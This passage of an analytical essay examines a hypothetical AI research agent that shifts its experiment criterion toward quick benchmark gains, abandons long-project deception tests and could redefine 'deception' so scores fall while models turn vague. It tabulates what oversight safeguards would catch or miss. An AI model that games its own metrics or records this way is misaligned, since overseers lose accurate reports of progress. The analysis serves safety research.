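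The new criterion has some merit. In the August study, audits rated the untrained model's deception at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the benchmark ranking reduced this to 5.4, so quick experiments can be worthwhile. But the top-ranked method did no better, scoring 5.7. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods for this failure. If the pattern holds, the agent's revision would help at first, but the agent would then spend hundreds of hours raising a benchmark score that no longer reflected much improvement in behaviour.

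The revision is drift if the user also wanted models that are honest in long projects, and a few more long experiments would have found a way to achieve this. Each of the usual safeguards would catch some versions of the problem and miss others.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that the agent can't edit | Altered questions or scores | A decision to work only on what the benchmark measures |
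| Check for refusals of harmless requests | Models that avoid lying by refusing to answer | Models that answer honestly in short conversations but hide failures in long projects |
| Human approval of each revision | Revisions with obviously bad reasons | This revision, because "more gain per hour" sounds sensible |
| Log of rankings before and after | The fall of every long experiment to the bottom | Long experiments that the agent never proposed |
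| Held-out benchmark of short conversations | Methods that work only on the original questions | Deception that appears only in long projects |
| Audit of long projects | Lack of progress on hidden failures | Rare failures, and kinds that the auditors didn't think of |

A prediction in the log could make the revision look better than it is. The agent might predict that at least five of its next twenty experiments will raise the benchmark score. The prediction would probably come true, because the new criterion selects experiments to raise that score. The agent should instead log a prediction about something the criterion doesn't reward, such as how often the trained model reports a failed step in a long project.

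The records in the August study would have the same gap. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then froze the text, which is a strong protection against explanations invented later to fit the results. But the required sections cover only the chosen method, not the candidates the agent ranked below it, so a reader could study every paper without learning that the agent had stopped considering long projects.

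A control run could also favour the wrong criterion. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the original ones. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, as separate problems that may need separate fixes. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method generalises, but if the testers of the invented agent did the same, the branches with the new criterion would probably score higher because both benchmarks would consist of short conversations.

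Testing long projects directly would avoid this but could take an enormous amount of machine time. Suppose the untrained model hides a failure in 40% of projects and a new method halves that rate. About 80 projects with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the original rate is 2%, the same chance requires about 2,300 projects with each model. At two days per project, all 4,600 would take roughly 25 years of machine time, though many machines could share the work. The agent therefore prefers quick experiments partly because long projects are hard to test in sufficient numbers, and people who choose experiments face the same temptation.

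The most practical limit is probably to reserve some of the agent's hours for work that its criterion might neglect. If the user requires the agent to spend 30% of its remaining 800 hours on long projects, it has to run five more of them whatever its criterion favours. Five experiments may not be enough to find a solution, but they stop the agent from abandoning the question and provide some evidence that doesn't come from short conversations. The reserve works only if someone realises beforehand that long projects matter.

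All these safeguards become weaker if the agent can also change the definition of deception. For example, it might count a model as deceptive only when an answer given under pressure contradicts the same model's answer to a neutral question. This measure is sensible because it separates lying from ignorance, but a model can improve its score by answering neutral questions vaguely, which leaves no clear belief to contradict. One of the human researchers in the August study anticipated this problem and proposed checking that the model still gave definite answers to neutral questions. If the agent doesn't add such a check, every later experiment will reward vagueness, and deception will appear to fall steadily in the log.
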